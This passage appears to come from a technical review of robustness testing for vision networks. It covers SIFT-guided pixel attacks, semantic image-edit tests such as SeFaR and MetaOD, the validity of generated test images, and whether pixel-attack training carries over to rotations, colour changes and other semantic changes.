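| Superpixels | Whether another division of the image works better |
| Gradients of a surrogate network | How much a different network's knowledge is worth |

The borrowed keypoints are the most informative control. Their number, sizes and strengths are realistic, and they are concentrated near the middle of the image about as much as the image's own keypoints are, but they are unrelated to the objects in it. If they work just as well, SIFT's analysis of the image adds nothing to the search.

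Player I should have the same number of options under every start, because a tree with fewer branches is easier to search. For the uniform start, this means dividing the image into as many equal blocks as it has keypoints. Any queries used to build a map must count towards the limit. Measuring the target network's sensitivity would require queries, but SIFT and superpixels do not.

The tester should record success after, say, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 queries. A lead that disappears by 10,000 would confirm that SIFT gives only a head start. Repeating the test with a search that judges every swap by the network's scores, as Sparse-RS does, would also help, because keypoints may help tree search without helping a search with better feedback.

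Each start should be run on the same images, several times with different random choices. The tester can then compare two starts using only the images where one succeeds and the other fails, as *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* does when comparing attacks. Suppose that, out of 1,000 images, the keypoint start succeeds on 40 where the uniform start fails, and the reverse happens on 20. The success rates differ by only two percentage points, but if the starts were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur less than 2% of the time.

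For one-pixel errors, a tester could skip the search and try every pixel of a traffic-light image in both black and white. This takes 25,088 queries per image, or about 25 million for 1,000 images, which is manageable for a network as small as Burg's. It would find every pixel that causes an error on its own. Adding up the probability that each starting distribution gives to those pixels would then show how much better than chance SIFT's first guess is.

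## What do tests that change objects, colours or weather find?

A semantic test searches over named properties instead of pixels, so it has far fewer options to try. A tester may care about only a few dozen colours, vehicle types and kinds of weather, whereas a traffic-light image has 25,088 possible single-pixel moves. *XMutant* (2025), a tool that tests networks through such properties, relies on the same advantage. Semantic changes are harder to make, though, because turning a car into a truck takes an image generator, which may also alter other things, while a program can turn a pixel white in one step.

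### Robustness to a named change

*RBT4DNN* (2025) defines semantic-feature robustness as agreement between a network's outputs before and after an edit:

N(x) = N(Δ(x, f)), for every image x and every feature f in a chosen set

Here Δ(x, f) is the image x after an edit to the feature f. If f is the thickness of a handwritten digit, a robust network gives the thick and thin versions of each digit the same label.

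The definition suits classifiers, but a driving network outputs numbers for acceleration and steering, and almost any edit will shift them slightly. *SeFaR* therefore tests whether the network follows a rule, which consists of a condition and the behaviour it requires. Suppose the rule is not to accelerate when a vehicle is close ahead. If an edit changes the acceleration output from −0.4 to −0.1, the network passes because the car still isn't accelerating. The edit must leave the condition true, because the car is allowed to accelerate when the road ahead is clear.

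Early tests changed the whole picture with a formula. *DeepHunter* (2018) used eight such changes, including brightness, blur and rotation, within limits meant to keep the content the same for a human viewer. Generative networks later let testers transfer snow between photographs or close the eyes in a portrait, as Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) describe in *How Multi-Modal LLMs Reshape Visual Deep Learning Testing?* In *Towards Automated Testing and Robustification by Semantic Adversarial Data Generation*, Shetty, Fritz and Schiele edited images to make plausible pictures on which a particular model fails. Simulators can render a street in any weather, although some failures may occur only in the simulation. In *Natural Adversaries*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2024) rearranged ordinary roadside objects and found layouts that made a car's perception system mistake the colour of a traffic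 light. With diffusion models, testers can now request almost any change by describing it in words.

### A tree of things that should not matter

A test with *SeFaR* starts from a rule, such as this one based on Virginia's driving code: if a vehicle is in front, in the same lane and within 10 metres, the car must not accelerate. The tester supplies images on which the network already obeys the rule, and a tree of properties that should make no difference to it. Part of the tree for this rule is:

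- Vehicle in front: type, colour, anything else
- Type: truck, bus, sedan, anything else (only one at a time)
- Colour: black, green, blue, anything else (in any combination)

The "anything else" entries allow for properties that nobody listed. Someone who knows the subject has to keep relevant properties out of the tree. For example, if a rule forbids passing a stopped school bus, changing the bus into a sedan would make the rule irrelevant.

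The first round changes broad properties, such as the vehicle in front. The program sends each image to Qwen-Image-Edit, an image-editing diffusion model, with one instruction describing the change and another listing changes to avoid. It requests ten versions, runs the network on all of them and keeps those where the network breaks the rule.

A vision-language model, which answers written questions about pictures, then compares each failing image with its original. The program prompts the model to identify which of the listed properties changed, and then what else changed. It groups answers with similar meanings, such as "Blue" and "Dark Blue", and treats the largest groups as possible causes of failure. In the next round, it applies only one of these changes at a time to the original images. It drops or postpones properties that cause few failures and explores the others in more detail.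 This process identified teal as a colour that led to failures, although teal was not in the original tree.

The later rounds are necessary because the most common property among the failures may not be the one most likely to cause a failure. Blue accounted for 69% of the image pairs in the colour analysis, but when the program changed vehicles only to blue, the network failed 11.3% of the tests, compared with 39.7% for green. This could happen if the editor paints cars blue more often than green. For example, if it paints 60 cars blue and 5 green, and the network fails on 10% of the blue cars and 40% of the green ones, there will be six blue failures and two green ones.

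### Green cars, lighting and dust storms

The researchers tested three networks. One had learned to control a car from pictures made by the CARLA driving simulator. Another detects traffic cones and pedestrians for an experimental rover at NASA's Ames Research Center. The third marks big rocks in photographs taken by NASA's rovers on Mars. For each rule and property, the researchers edited each of 100 starting images ten times, which gave 1,000 tests.

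| Rule | What the edit changed | Tests failed |
|---|---|---|
| Do not accelerate towards a close vehicle | Vehicle colour to green | 39.7% |
| | Vehicle colour to blue | 11.3% |
| | Vehicle type to truck | 10.5% |
| | Vehicle to a green truck | 25.5% |
| Accelerate at a green light if the road is clear | Whole background | 63.7% |
| | Lighting | 19.2% |
| Do not steer left from the leftmost lane | Whole background | 90.3% |
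| | Lighting | 29.1% |
| | Traffic-light pole | 26.7% |
| | Lighting and traffic-light pole | 51.3% |
| Detect big rocks on Mars | Weather to a dust storm | 2.4% |

A car's colour doesn't affect how solid it is, so the failures in the first row are a serious fault if the edits are sound. The Mars network had no failures in strong winds or sun glare. For the Ames rover, changing several parts of the background at once generally caused more failures than changing one.

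*SeFaR* reports an overall failure rate of 16.3%, but this average excludes combinations of rule and property for which the first round found no failures, such as background changes for four of the seven driving rules. Including them would lower the figure.

The 1,000 tests are also less informative than tests on 1,000 separate scenes would be, because they use ten versions of each of 100 photographs. The dust storm caused 24 failures, which could all come from three photographs. The 397 failures with green vehicles must come from at least 40, so that problem is more widespread.

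The researchers conclude that combined changes make the network more vulnerable, but their figures are mixed. If lighting and the traffic-light pole caused failures independently, changing both would cause 48% of tests to fail, close to the measured 51.3%. Green trucks caused fewer failures than green vehicles overall.

The high failure rates for changes to whole backgrounds are the hardest to interpret. This network learned from simulated pictures, and a diffusion model may add photographic texture along with the new trees and buildings, so the network might be reacting to the texture. A useful control would be to run each picture through the editor with an instruction that changes nothing important, then count the failures. For the steering rule, the failure rate also depends on the smallest leftward angle that counts as steering left.

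### Cutting out objects and pasting them elsewhere

Other tests take whole objects from photographs. In *Metamorphic Testing for Object Detection Systems*, Wang and Su (2019) built MetaOD, a program that pastes an extra object into a scene and checks whether a detector still finds everything else. If a street contains two cars and a cyclist, adding a third car to an empty part of the road should not cause the detector to miss the cyclist.

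MetaOD finds objects by instance segmentation, in which a neural network outlines each object pixel by pixel and labels it. From 1,000 photographs it cut out 5,843 objects, then discarded the smallest 90%, which were often blurred or incomplete. For each new scene it picks an object that resembles one already there, scales it to match and pastes it where it doesn't overlap any other object. Because the pasted object may look unnatural, MetaOD ignores the detector's result for it and compares only the other detections.

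This approach, metamorphic testing, needs no human labels because it relies on a known relation between two outputs. However, a mismatch shows only that at least one of the outputs is wrong, not which one. If the detector missed the cyclist at first and found it after the edit, MetaOD would count an error even though the new output is better.

Wang and Su tested eight object detectors, including services from Amazon, Google, IBM and Microsoft, and reported errors on 38,345 of 292,206 images, or 13.1%. Both counts include 9,386 follow-up images, all of them failures, which the program made by moving a pasted object that had already caused an error. Without them, the rate was 10.2%. In about 800 failures that Wang and Su checked by hand, the detectors had missed an object or reported one where there was none.

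They also compared placement guided by the image's content with random placement, a kind of comparison that is missing for SIFT. In a trial on 50 photographs, pasting a bird close to an existing object caused 2,529 errors, while pasting it at random caused 1,454 with the same number of insertions. Using the image's content to choose places therefore helped this search considerably. However, the content used was the location of whole objects, so the result does not show that keypoints would help.

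Woodlief, Elbaum and Sullivan (2022), in *Semantic Image Fuzzing of AI Perception Systems*, made 150,000 test images from street photographs in which people had already labelled every pixel. They made a third by recolouring cars, a third by adding cars and a third by adding pedestrians. When their program pastes in a car, it also changes the labels of the pixels that the car covers, so a tester can check whether the network recognises the new car. This avoids labelling the new image by hand, which can take more than 90 minutes for a single street photograph.

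To keep the pictures plausible, the program pastes a car at the pixel position it had in its original photograph. The two scenes must have their vanishing points in the same quarter of the image, the car's lower left corner must be on the road, and the brightness must match within about 2%. These checks still let through cars of the wrong size, a car on top of a person walking a dog, and cars without shadows. Recolouring a red car could also turn its brake lights blue. *AutoMT* (2025) accounts for lighting and shadows when it adds an object, then generates a short video from the edited picture.

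Segmentation gives a car an outline and a name, so a program can move or recolour it as a unit. SIFT finds separate keypoints and doesn't identify which belong to the car and which to the road. But segmentation programs must be trained on the types of object they outline, while SIFT needs no training. Segmentation can also produce poor cut-outs, many of which MetaOD had to discard.

### When the edit changes the right answer

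The main objection to semantic tests is that the edit may change which output is correct. If an edit turns a 5 into a 6 and the classifier outputs "6", the test counts a correct output as a failure.

Even if only a small share of edits change the right answer, a large share of the reported failures can be false. Suppose that 40 of 1,000 edits change the right answer, and the network gives the new right answer for all 40. The test counts these as failures because it expects the old answer. If the network also makes real errors on 5% of the other 960 images, the test will report 88 failures, of which 40 are false. Unchecked failures are less trustworthy when the network is more accurate, because false alarms then make up a larger share of them. If the network errs on only 1% of the valid images, 40 of about 50 reported failures are false.

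Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, used five programs to generate images that classifiers got wrong, then asked 220 people what the images showed. Two people judged each image, and the researchers discarded images when the two disagreed about validity. For photographs of house numbers, most images still showed a recognisable digit, but on average only 38% of those showed the original one. One program, Sinvad, produced a recognisable digit 90% of the time but preserved the original in only 9% of those images.

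Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, repeated the exercise with newer generators and 364 assessors. These are the results for Stable Diffusion, a diffusion model, with the larger of two step sizes:

| Images | Misclassified | Recognisable to both assessors | Also kept the original label | Confirmed errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
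| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 87 | 35 | 12 | 14% |
| House numbers | 95 | 22 | 4 | 4% |
| Small colour pictures (CIFAR-10) | 87 | 54 | 37 | 43% |
| Teddy bears (ImageNet) | 87 | 82 | 46 | 53% |
| Pizzas (ImageNet) | 73 | 73 | 63 | 86% |

Only 4 of the 95 apparent errors on house numbers were confirmed. One extra stroke can turn a digit into a different digit, which is a much smaller change than it takes to turn a pizza into something else.

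*SeFaR* probably has fewer bad edits than this, because it uses a newer editor and requests a named change instead of adjusting each image towards an error. Maryam and colleagues' program changed the generator's internal numbers and kept the images that came closest to fooling the classifier, so it tended to favour images whose true label had changed.

To check the edits, the researchers trained classifiers to detect whether each rule's condition still held. For the Mars pictures, they asked a vision-language model whether the image contained big rocks. The condition held in 93.4% of the images on average, with 91.3% for the driving network, 95.5% for the Ames rover and 99.7% for Mars. The lowest rate was 71.4%, for changes to the density of trees in the green-light test. After looking at examples, the researchers concluded that their classifiers had wrongly rejected valid images. They also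 noticed that the green light was not always clearly visible in the original picture. It may therefore be unfair to count some of the network's failures under this rule.

These rates cover all the edited images, but a developer needs the rate among the images that the network failed on. If the driving average also applied to edits of the vehicle ahead, 87 of every 1,000 pictures would no longer meet the condition, perhaps because the editor had moved or removed the vehicle. If the network accelerated in all 87, only 26 of the 113 failures for blue vehicles would be real, but at least 310 of the 397 for green vehicles would be. The finding about green vehicles is therefore much more reliable than the one about blue vehicles or trucks. At the Mars average, only about three of the dust storm pictures would be bad, compared with 24 failures.

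A picture may also meet the condition and still contain unintended changes. Wang, Yuan and colleagues had 20 doctoral students rate edits from 0 to 5 on whether the requested change appeared and whether everything else stayed the same. When adding snow to street scenes, one system scored 0.1 for the snow and 5.0 for preserving the rest, because it changed almost nothing. An older method designed for weather scored 4.2 for the snow and 0.2 for the rest. A tester needs both scores, because a system that returns the original picture would make any network look robust.

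More recent audits still find many flaws in edited images. In *EditInspector* (2025), people judged that 85% of edits made from written instructions carried out the request, but 38% had significant visual artefacts. Results were better in *RePair* (2026), where reviewers checked 800 edited pictures and captions and found 60 not clearly valid. In 21 of those, the editor had redrawn the whole scene instead of changing one part. *V-SEAM* (2025) outlines the target with a segmentation model and edits only that region, which altered the rest of the image less than redrawing everything did.

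Automatic checks can remove some of the invalid test images. *Efficient Domain Augmentation for Autonomous Driving Testing Using Diffusion Models* (2024) compared such a check with human judgement on images of driving scenes. The check wrongly accepted 3% of the images and wrongly discarded 18% of the valid ones. Discarding valid images mostly wastes computing time, unless they are the unusual scenes that the tester most wants to keep. Checks that only compare an image with the training data are less useful. Riccio and Tonella found that two of them accepted every generated ImageNet picture, including some that people saw as meaningless patchworks. *Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports discarding edited images with severe artefacts or the wrong object, but still describes a fully controlled set of test images as hard to build.

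### "Trucks cause failures" and a list of pixels

A developer who learns that trucks cause failures can look for trucks in the training data, collect more photographs of them, or keep the car away from routes with heavy goods traffic until they fix the fault. They can also check the finding without the image editor by comparing real photographs of trucks and cars at the same distance. A list of changed pixels doesn't suggest any of these steps, because it applies to only one picture. In another picture of the same street, different pixels would probably have to change to cause a failure.

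However, the list of pixel changes is more certain than a claim about trucks, because anyone can apply the same changes and get the same wrong label. If only two pixels of a stop sign have changed, nobody will doubt that it is still a stop sign. The claim about trucks depends on the editor, the vision-language model and the check that the rule still applies. It also doesn't identify what causes the failures, which could be that a truck is taller than a car, hides more of the road or has differently placed lights. The developer would have to vary these features separately, for example by testing a car and a van of the same colour. The network also passed most of the truck tests, with a failure rate of 10.5%.

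Either result can supply new training examples. Wang and Su retrained one detector on MetaOD's failing images and raised its average precision, a standard accuracy score for detectors, from 9.3 to 10.5 out of 100. That is a real gain for a weak detector, but the developer still has to check that the retrained network also works on new scenes.

A semantic test that finds no failures gives limited reassurance, regardless of how the network responds to pixel attacks. If none of 100 independently chosen photographs leads to a failure in strong winds, the true failure rate for similar photographs could still be about 3%. Ten versions of each photograph would cover more kinds of wind but add no new terrain.

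## Does resistance to pixel attacks carry over to semantic changes?

Training a network to resist pixel attacks can help it cope with some other changes to a picture, but can also make it worse at handling rotations, shifts and new colours. The effect seems to depend largely on whether the change alters fine detail, as pixel attacks do, or moves or recolours the whole picture.

### Training on attacked pictures

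The usual way to make a network resist an attack is adversarial training, which Zhong and colleagues used against sparse attacks. For each training picture x with correct label y, a program looks for the most damaging altered version x′ and adjusts the network's parameters θ to do better on it. The goal is

min<sub>θ</sub> E[ max<sub>x′</sub> L(N<sub>θ</sub>(x′), y) ]

where L is the loss, a number that grows as the output gets further from the correct label, and E is the average over the training pictures.

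Adversarial training searches only the alterations that the developer allows. Under an L-infinity limit, for example, the search can't rotate the picture or repaint a red car blue. Any improvement on those changes is a side effect. The training also usually lowers accuracy on unaltered pictures.

### The same design with and without the training

Three studies compared ordinary networks with networks of the same design trained to resist pixel attacks, testing both on other kinds of change. In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) rotated each picture by up to 30 degrees and shifted it by up to about a tenth of its width and height. They tried all 775 combinations of 31 angles, five horizontal shifts and five vertical shifts, and counted the network as correct on a picture only if it classified every version correctly.

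Hsiung, Tsai and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Compositional Adversarial Robustness*, changed a picture's hue, saturation, brightness, contrast and rotation one after another. Their program used gradients to choose the size of each change and searched for the most damaging order.

*Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues, 2019) introduces a benchmark of eight attacks that developers are not supposed to use in training. The attacks warp the picture, pixelate it, shift colours within horizontal bars, alter its compressed JPEG form, or overlay it with snow, wood-like rings, coloured polygons or patterned noise. A network's score is its average accuracy over the eight attacks.

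The table gives accuracy before and after each attack. All the pixel-trained networks in it learned from L-infinity attacks.

| Pictures | Change | Ordinary network | Pixel-trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Rotation and shift | 99.3% → 26.0% | 98.7% → 1.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | Rotation and shift | 92.6% → 2.8% | 80.2% → 6.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Colour, contrast and rotation | 95.2% → 44.2% | 87.0% → 21.3% |
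| ImageNet | Colour, contrast and rotation | 76.1% → 20.6% | 62.4% → 9.0% |
| ImageNet | Eight unforeseen attacks | 76.1% → 1.6% | 54.5% → 10.0% |

Under the colour, contrast and rotation attack, the networks trained to resist pixel attacks were less than half as accurate as the ordinary ones. Their lower starting accuracy explains only a small part of this gap. On CIFAR-10, the ordinary network kept 46% of its original accuracy and the pixel-trained one kept 24%. Hsiung and colleagues found a similar gap with three other training methods on a different network design, which gave accuracies of 8% to 10%, compared with 30% after ordinary training. When the attack also included faint pixel noise, the pixel-trained networks were more accurate than the ordinary ones. On CIFAR-10, the first ordinary network fell to 0% and its pixel-trained counterpart to 3.7%.

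On MNIST, the network trained to resist pixel attacks lost more accuracy than the ordinary one because of shifts. With shifts alone, the ordinary network had 89.8% accuracy and the pixel-trained one had 34.1%. With rotations alone, both had about 71% or 72%.

Training on rotated and shifted images helps far more than training against pixel attacks. Engstrom and colleagues tried ten random movements of each training picture and trained on the worst, which raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 2.8% to 69.2%. They also found that gradient methods, which work well for pixel attacks, are poor at finding harmful rotations and shifts. A gradient search reduced the ordinary CIFAR-10 network's accuracy only to 62.7%, while picking the worst of ten random movements reduced it to 20.1%, so a tester who relied on gradients would have missed most of the failures.

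### Fine detail and broad changes

Pixel training raised accuracy under all eight attacks in the benchmark but did harm elsewhere. This is probably because most of the eight attacks adjust many local values, such as the brightness of individual snowflakes, and so somewhat resemble pixel noise, whereas a rotation or a change of hue has one setting for the whole picture. The pattern isn't exact, since accuracy under the polygons and the patterned noise stayed near 1% even after pixel training.

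Dunn, Hanu and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Robustness to Context-Sensitive Feature Perturbations of Different Granularities*, give more direct support. They altered the internal values of an image generator, a network that builds a picture in stages. Altering an early layer changes coarse features, and altering a later one changes finer features. Leading classifiers were not robust to either kind of change, and training them against pixel attacks made them less robust to coarse changes.

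The strength of the training matters too. In an earlier version of the paper on unforeseen adversaries, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) trained 48 networks on 100 ImageNet classes, each with a different attack or strength. To score a network, they divided its accuracy under an attack by the best accuracy that training against that same attack had achieved, then multiplied by 100. These are the results for L-infinity training, with its strength given in brightness levels out of 255:

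| Training strength | Accuracy on unaltered pictures | Score against L-infinity attacks | Average score against six other attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| 8 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| 16 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |

The other attacks were warping, fog, snow, patterned noise, JPEG changes and an L1 pixel attack. Moderate training tripled the average score against them. Increasing the training strength from 4 to 16 levels improved the L-infinity score but lowered this average. Lower accuracy on unaltered pictures explains only part of the drop, since from 4 to 32 levels that accuracy fell by 16% of its value and the average score fell by 25%. A developer who tuned the training by its L-infinity score alone would have gone well past the best setting for the other attacks.

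### Why the two kinds of robustness have no common scale

Each of these percentages depends on how large a change the tester permits. A rotation test that stops at 5 degrees will give a better result than one that goes to 30, and nobody can say how many degrees match an L-infinity limit of 8/255. The percentages therefore don't show that a network is, for example, four times as resistant to pixel noise as to rotation.

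Pixel distance can't serve as the missing unit. Suppose a red car covers 300 pixels of a CIFAR-10 picture, and changing its hue turns each of those pixels from (0.8, 0.2, 0.2) to (0.2, 0.2, 0.8). Two channels change by 0.6 in each pixel, so the L2 distance is √(600 × 0.36) = 14.7, which is 29 times the common limit of 0.5. The table compares this with two other changes to a picture of the same size.

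| Change | Pixels changed | L2 distance | What a person sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red car turns blue | 300 | 14.7 | The same car in another colour |
| One black pixel turns white | 1 | 1.7 | A stray dot |
| One-pixel black and white stripes move sideways by one pixel | 1,024 | 55.4 | The same stripes |

The striped image is as far from the original as L2 distance allows, because every pixel value has switched from one end of its range to the other, yet a viewer would struggle to notice any difference. The white dot is a much smaller change by this measure but much easier to spot.

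Real photographs behave similarly. *A Closer Look at Robustness to L-infinity and Spatial Perturbations* (2022) compares each picture in the CIFAR-10 test set with a rotated, scaled and shifted copy. None of the copies fell within the usual L1, L2 or L-infinity limits. A guarantee of robustness within those limits therefore covers none of them, although most people would call each copy the same picture as the original.

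Kang and colleagues' scores partly address this problem. For any attack, a score of 50 means that a classifier reaches half the accuracy that training against that attack can achieve. This puts attacks on a scale of difficulty for current training methods, so the scores would change if someone found a better method. The scores don't measure how large a change looks to a person.

### Ranking the same networks twice

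Comparing networks within a single test avoids the problem of units. A tester can try two versions of a network on the same rotations, as the studies above did. A tester can also rank a group of networks under a pixel attack and check whether the order changes under a semantic test. The order may depend on how large a change each test permits, so it is worth repeating the ranking at several sizes.

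Hsiung and colleagues compared how the top ten CIFAR-10 networks on RobustBench, a public ranking by resistance to L-infinity attacks, ranked under a standard pixel attack and under their own attack. The agreement between the two rankings was 0.36 or 0.38, depending on how they ordered the changes in their attack, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. They take this as evidence that pixel tests are an incomplete measure of robustness. The evidence is weak, because with only ten networks, agreement below about 0.65 could easily be due to chance. They also report an agreement of only 0.16 between two versions of their own attack, one with a random order of changes and one with a planned order. The ten networks may have been too similar for any ranking to be stable.

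Kaufmann and colleagues provide clearer evidence because they tested a wider range of networks. They found that resistance to pixel attacks was correlated with resistance to their eight attacks, but distinct from it. The last column of the table below is an average calculated from their separate results, excluding the JPEG attack. That attack applies an L-infinity limit to the compressed picture, so it is probably the closest of the eight to an ordinary pixel attack.

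| Network | Accuracy under L-infinity attack (4/255) | Average over eight attacks | Average without JPEG |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 0.0% | 1.6% | 1.8% |
| ResNet-50, pixel-trained | 38.9% | 10.0% | 10.4% |
| ConvNeXt-base, pixel-trained | 58.0% | 22.3% | 20.0% |
| ConvNeXt-V2-large, ordinary | 0.0% | 19.2% | 21.9% |
| DINOv2, ordinary | 15.3% | 27.7% | 29.6% |

ConvNeXt-V2-large had no resistance to the pixel attack, but it did almost twice as well as the pixel-trained ResNet-50 on the eight other attacks. When the JPEG attack is excluded, it also did better than the pixel-trained ConvNeXt-base. A network can therefore have a fair amount of resistance to other attacks without any to the pixel attack. These networks differ in size and training data, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of pixel training.

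In these studies, all the networks trained against pixel attacks learned from attacks that make small changes to many pixels or limit the total size of the changes. It is still unknown how a network that withstands drastic changes to a few pixels, such as those made by the SIFT-guided search, would rank on a semantic test.

### Networks that recognise concepts first

The ranking of two networks can reverse even between different semantic changes. In *Interpretable but Fragile?*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (September 2026) tested concept bottleneck models, which first score properties that a person could name, such as the colour of a bird's wing, and then choose a label from those scores. Earlier studies disagreed about whether this makes a network more robust. Rasheed and colleagues found better accuracy under weak and moderate attacks, while Sinha and colleagues found that attacks could easily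 disrupt the concept scores.

Zhang and colleagues compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with a concept bottleneck model built on the same network. They used an image generator to produce pictures of birds from a collection with 200 species, then changed the pictures in two ways. Their "geometric" change adds noise to the generator's input code, which alters the picture smoothly but doesn't necessarily rotate or shift it. Their semantic change switches some of 15 concepts inside the generator between present and absent. They then counted how often the predicted species changed.

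| Change | Concepts flipped, on average | Predictions flipped: ordinary | Predictions flipped: bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric, size 0.05 | 0.4 | 27.1% | 31.4% |
| Geometric, size 0.5 | 3.2 | 86.3% | 87.8% |
| Semantic, one concept | 1 | 42.7% | 45.0% |
| Semantic, five concepts | 5 | 77.7% | 80.1% |
| Semantic, ten concepts | 10 | 90.0% | 90.4% |

The bottleneck model changed its prediction slightly more often in every setting. After a correction for testing nine settings, only the difference for five concepts was statistically significant. Even that result is less certain because the five samples of 200 pictures behind it could overlap. The number of flipped concepts did not reliably indicate how many predictions would change. Geometric noise that flipped about three concepts changed more predictions than deliberately flipping five.

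A flipped prediction is not always an error here, because changing a bird's wing colour may turn it into a different species. *SeFaR* has to guard against the same problem with edits. The flip rate also depends on the choice of labels. On a second collection, with ten very different classes, the strongest geometric noise flipped only 0.02% of the ordinary network's predictions. After Zhang and colleagues added five classes similar to the original ten, it flipped 12.8%.

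They also ran a deliberate attack that followed gradients through both the generator and the classifier. The bottleneck model had done slightly worse than the other model under random geometric noise, but it did better when the attack changed geometry through the generator's input code, with 37.5% accuracy against 29.5% at the smaller attack size. It did worse when the attack changed concepts, with 60.5% against 72%. Zhang and colleagues ran no attacks on pixels, and they state that their results do not replace such tests.

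### Averaging over new radar views

Semantic changes can also defend against pixel attacks. *Semantic Smoothing via Novel View Synthesis for Robust SAR Image Classification* (Brignac, Tian and colleagues, 2026) applies this defence to radar pictures of ten types of ground vehicle. A diffusion model takes the attacked picture and draws the same vehicle as radar would record it from other angles. The classifier labels each view, and the most common label is the final answer.

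They tested it against the gradient attacks FGSM, which takes one step, and PGD, which takes several. They also used OTSA, which adds false radar reflections to the vehicle.

| Attack | No defence | One new view | Vote over ten new views |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 85.1% | 94.7% |
| FGSM, size 0.001 | 57.6% | 84.7% | 94.7% |
| FGSM, size 0.005 | 0.2% | 83.5% | 94.4% |
| PGD, size 0.001 | 44.0% | 82.9% | 95.5% |
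| PGD, size 0.005 | 0.0% | 82.4% | 94.2% |
| OTSA, one reflection | 59.2% | 82.5% | 90.9% |
| OTSA, three reflections | 30.5% | 75.3% | 85.6% |

The undefended figures under attack seem to leave out pictures that the classifier got wrong before the attack. They fit fractions of 495 pictures, which is exactly 90% of the 550 that the defended figures fit. The paper, however, gives a total of 500. Counting all 550 would lower the undefended figures by a tenth and make the defence look slightly better still.

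Averaging over copies with random noise, a more common defence, did much worse. With very light noise, accuracy was 99.5% on unattacked pictures, higher than with the new views, but fell to 0% under the stronger PGD attack. With heavier noise, accuracy was below 30% even without an attack.

Every row of the table uses the same classifier, so we can also compare the two kinds of robustness fairly. Without an attack, the classifier correctly classified 85.1% of single new views, yet PGD could reduce its accuracy on the original pictures to 0%. Its robustness to new viewpoints gave it no protection against small pixel changes. However, the viewpoints were random, and a search for the worst one might have caused many more errors.

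Redrawing the picture protects the classifier, seemingly by removing most of the attacker's changes before the classifier sees them. But the attacks targeted only the classifier. An attacker who knew about the defence could optimise the changes to survive the redrawing, much as Athalye and colleagues optimised their turtle to fool a classifier from many viewpoints. Brignac and colleagues leave that test to future work.
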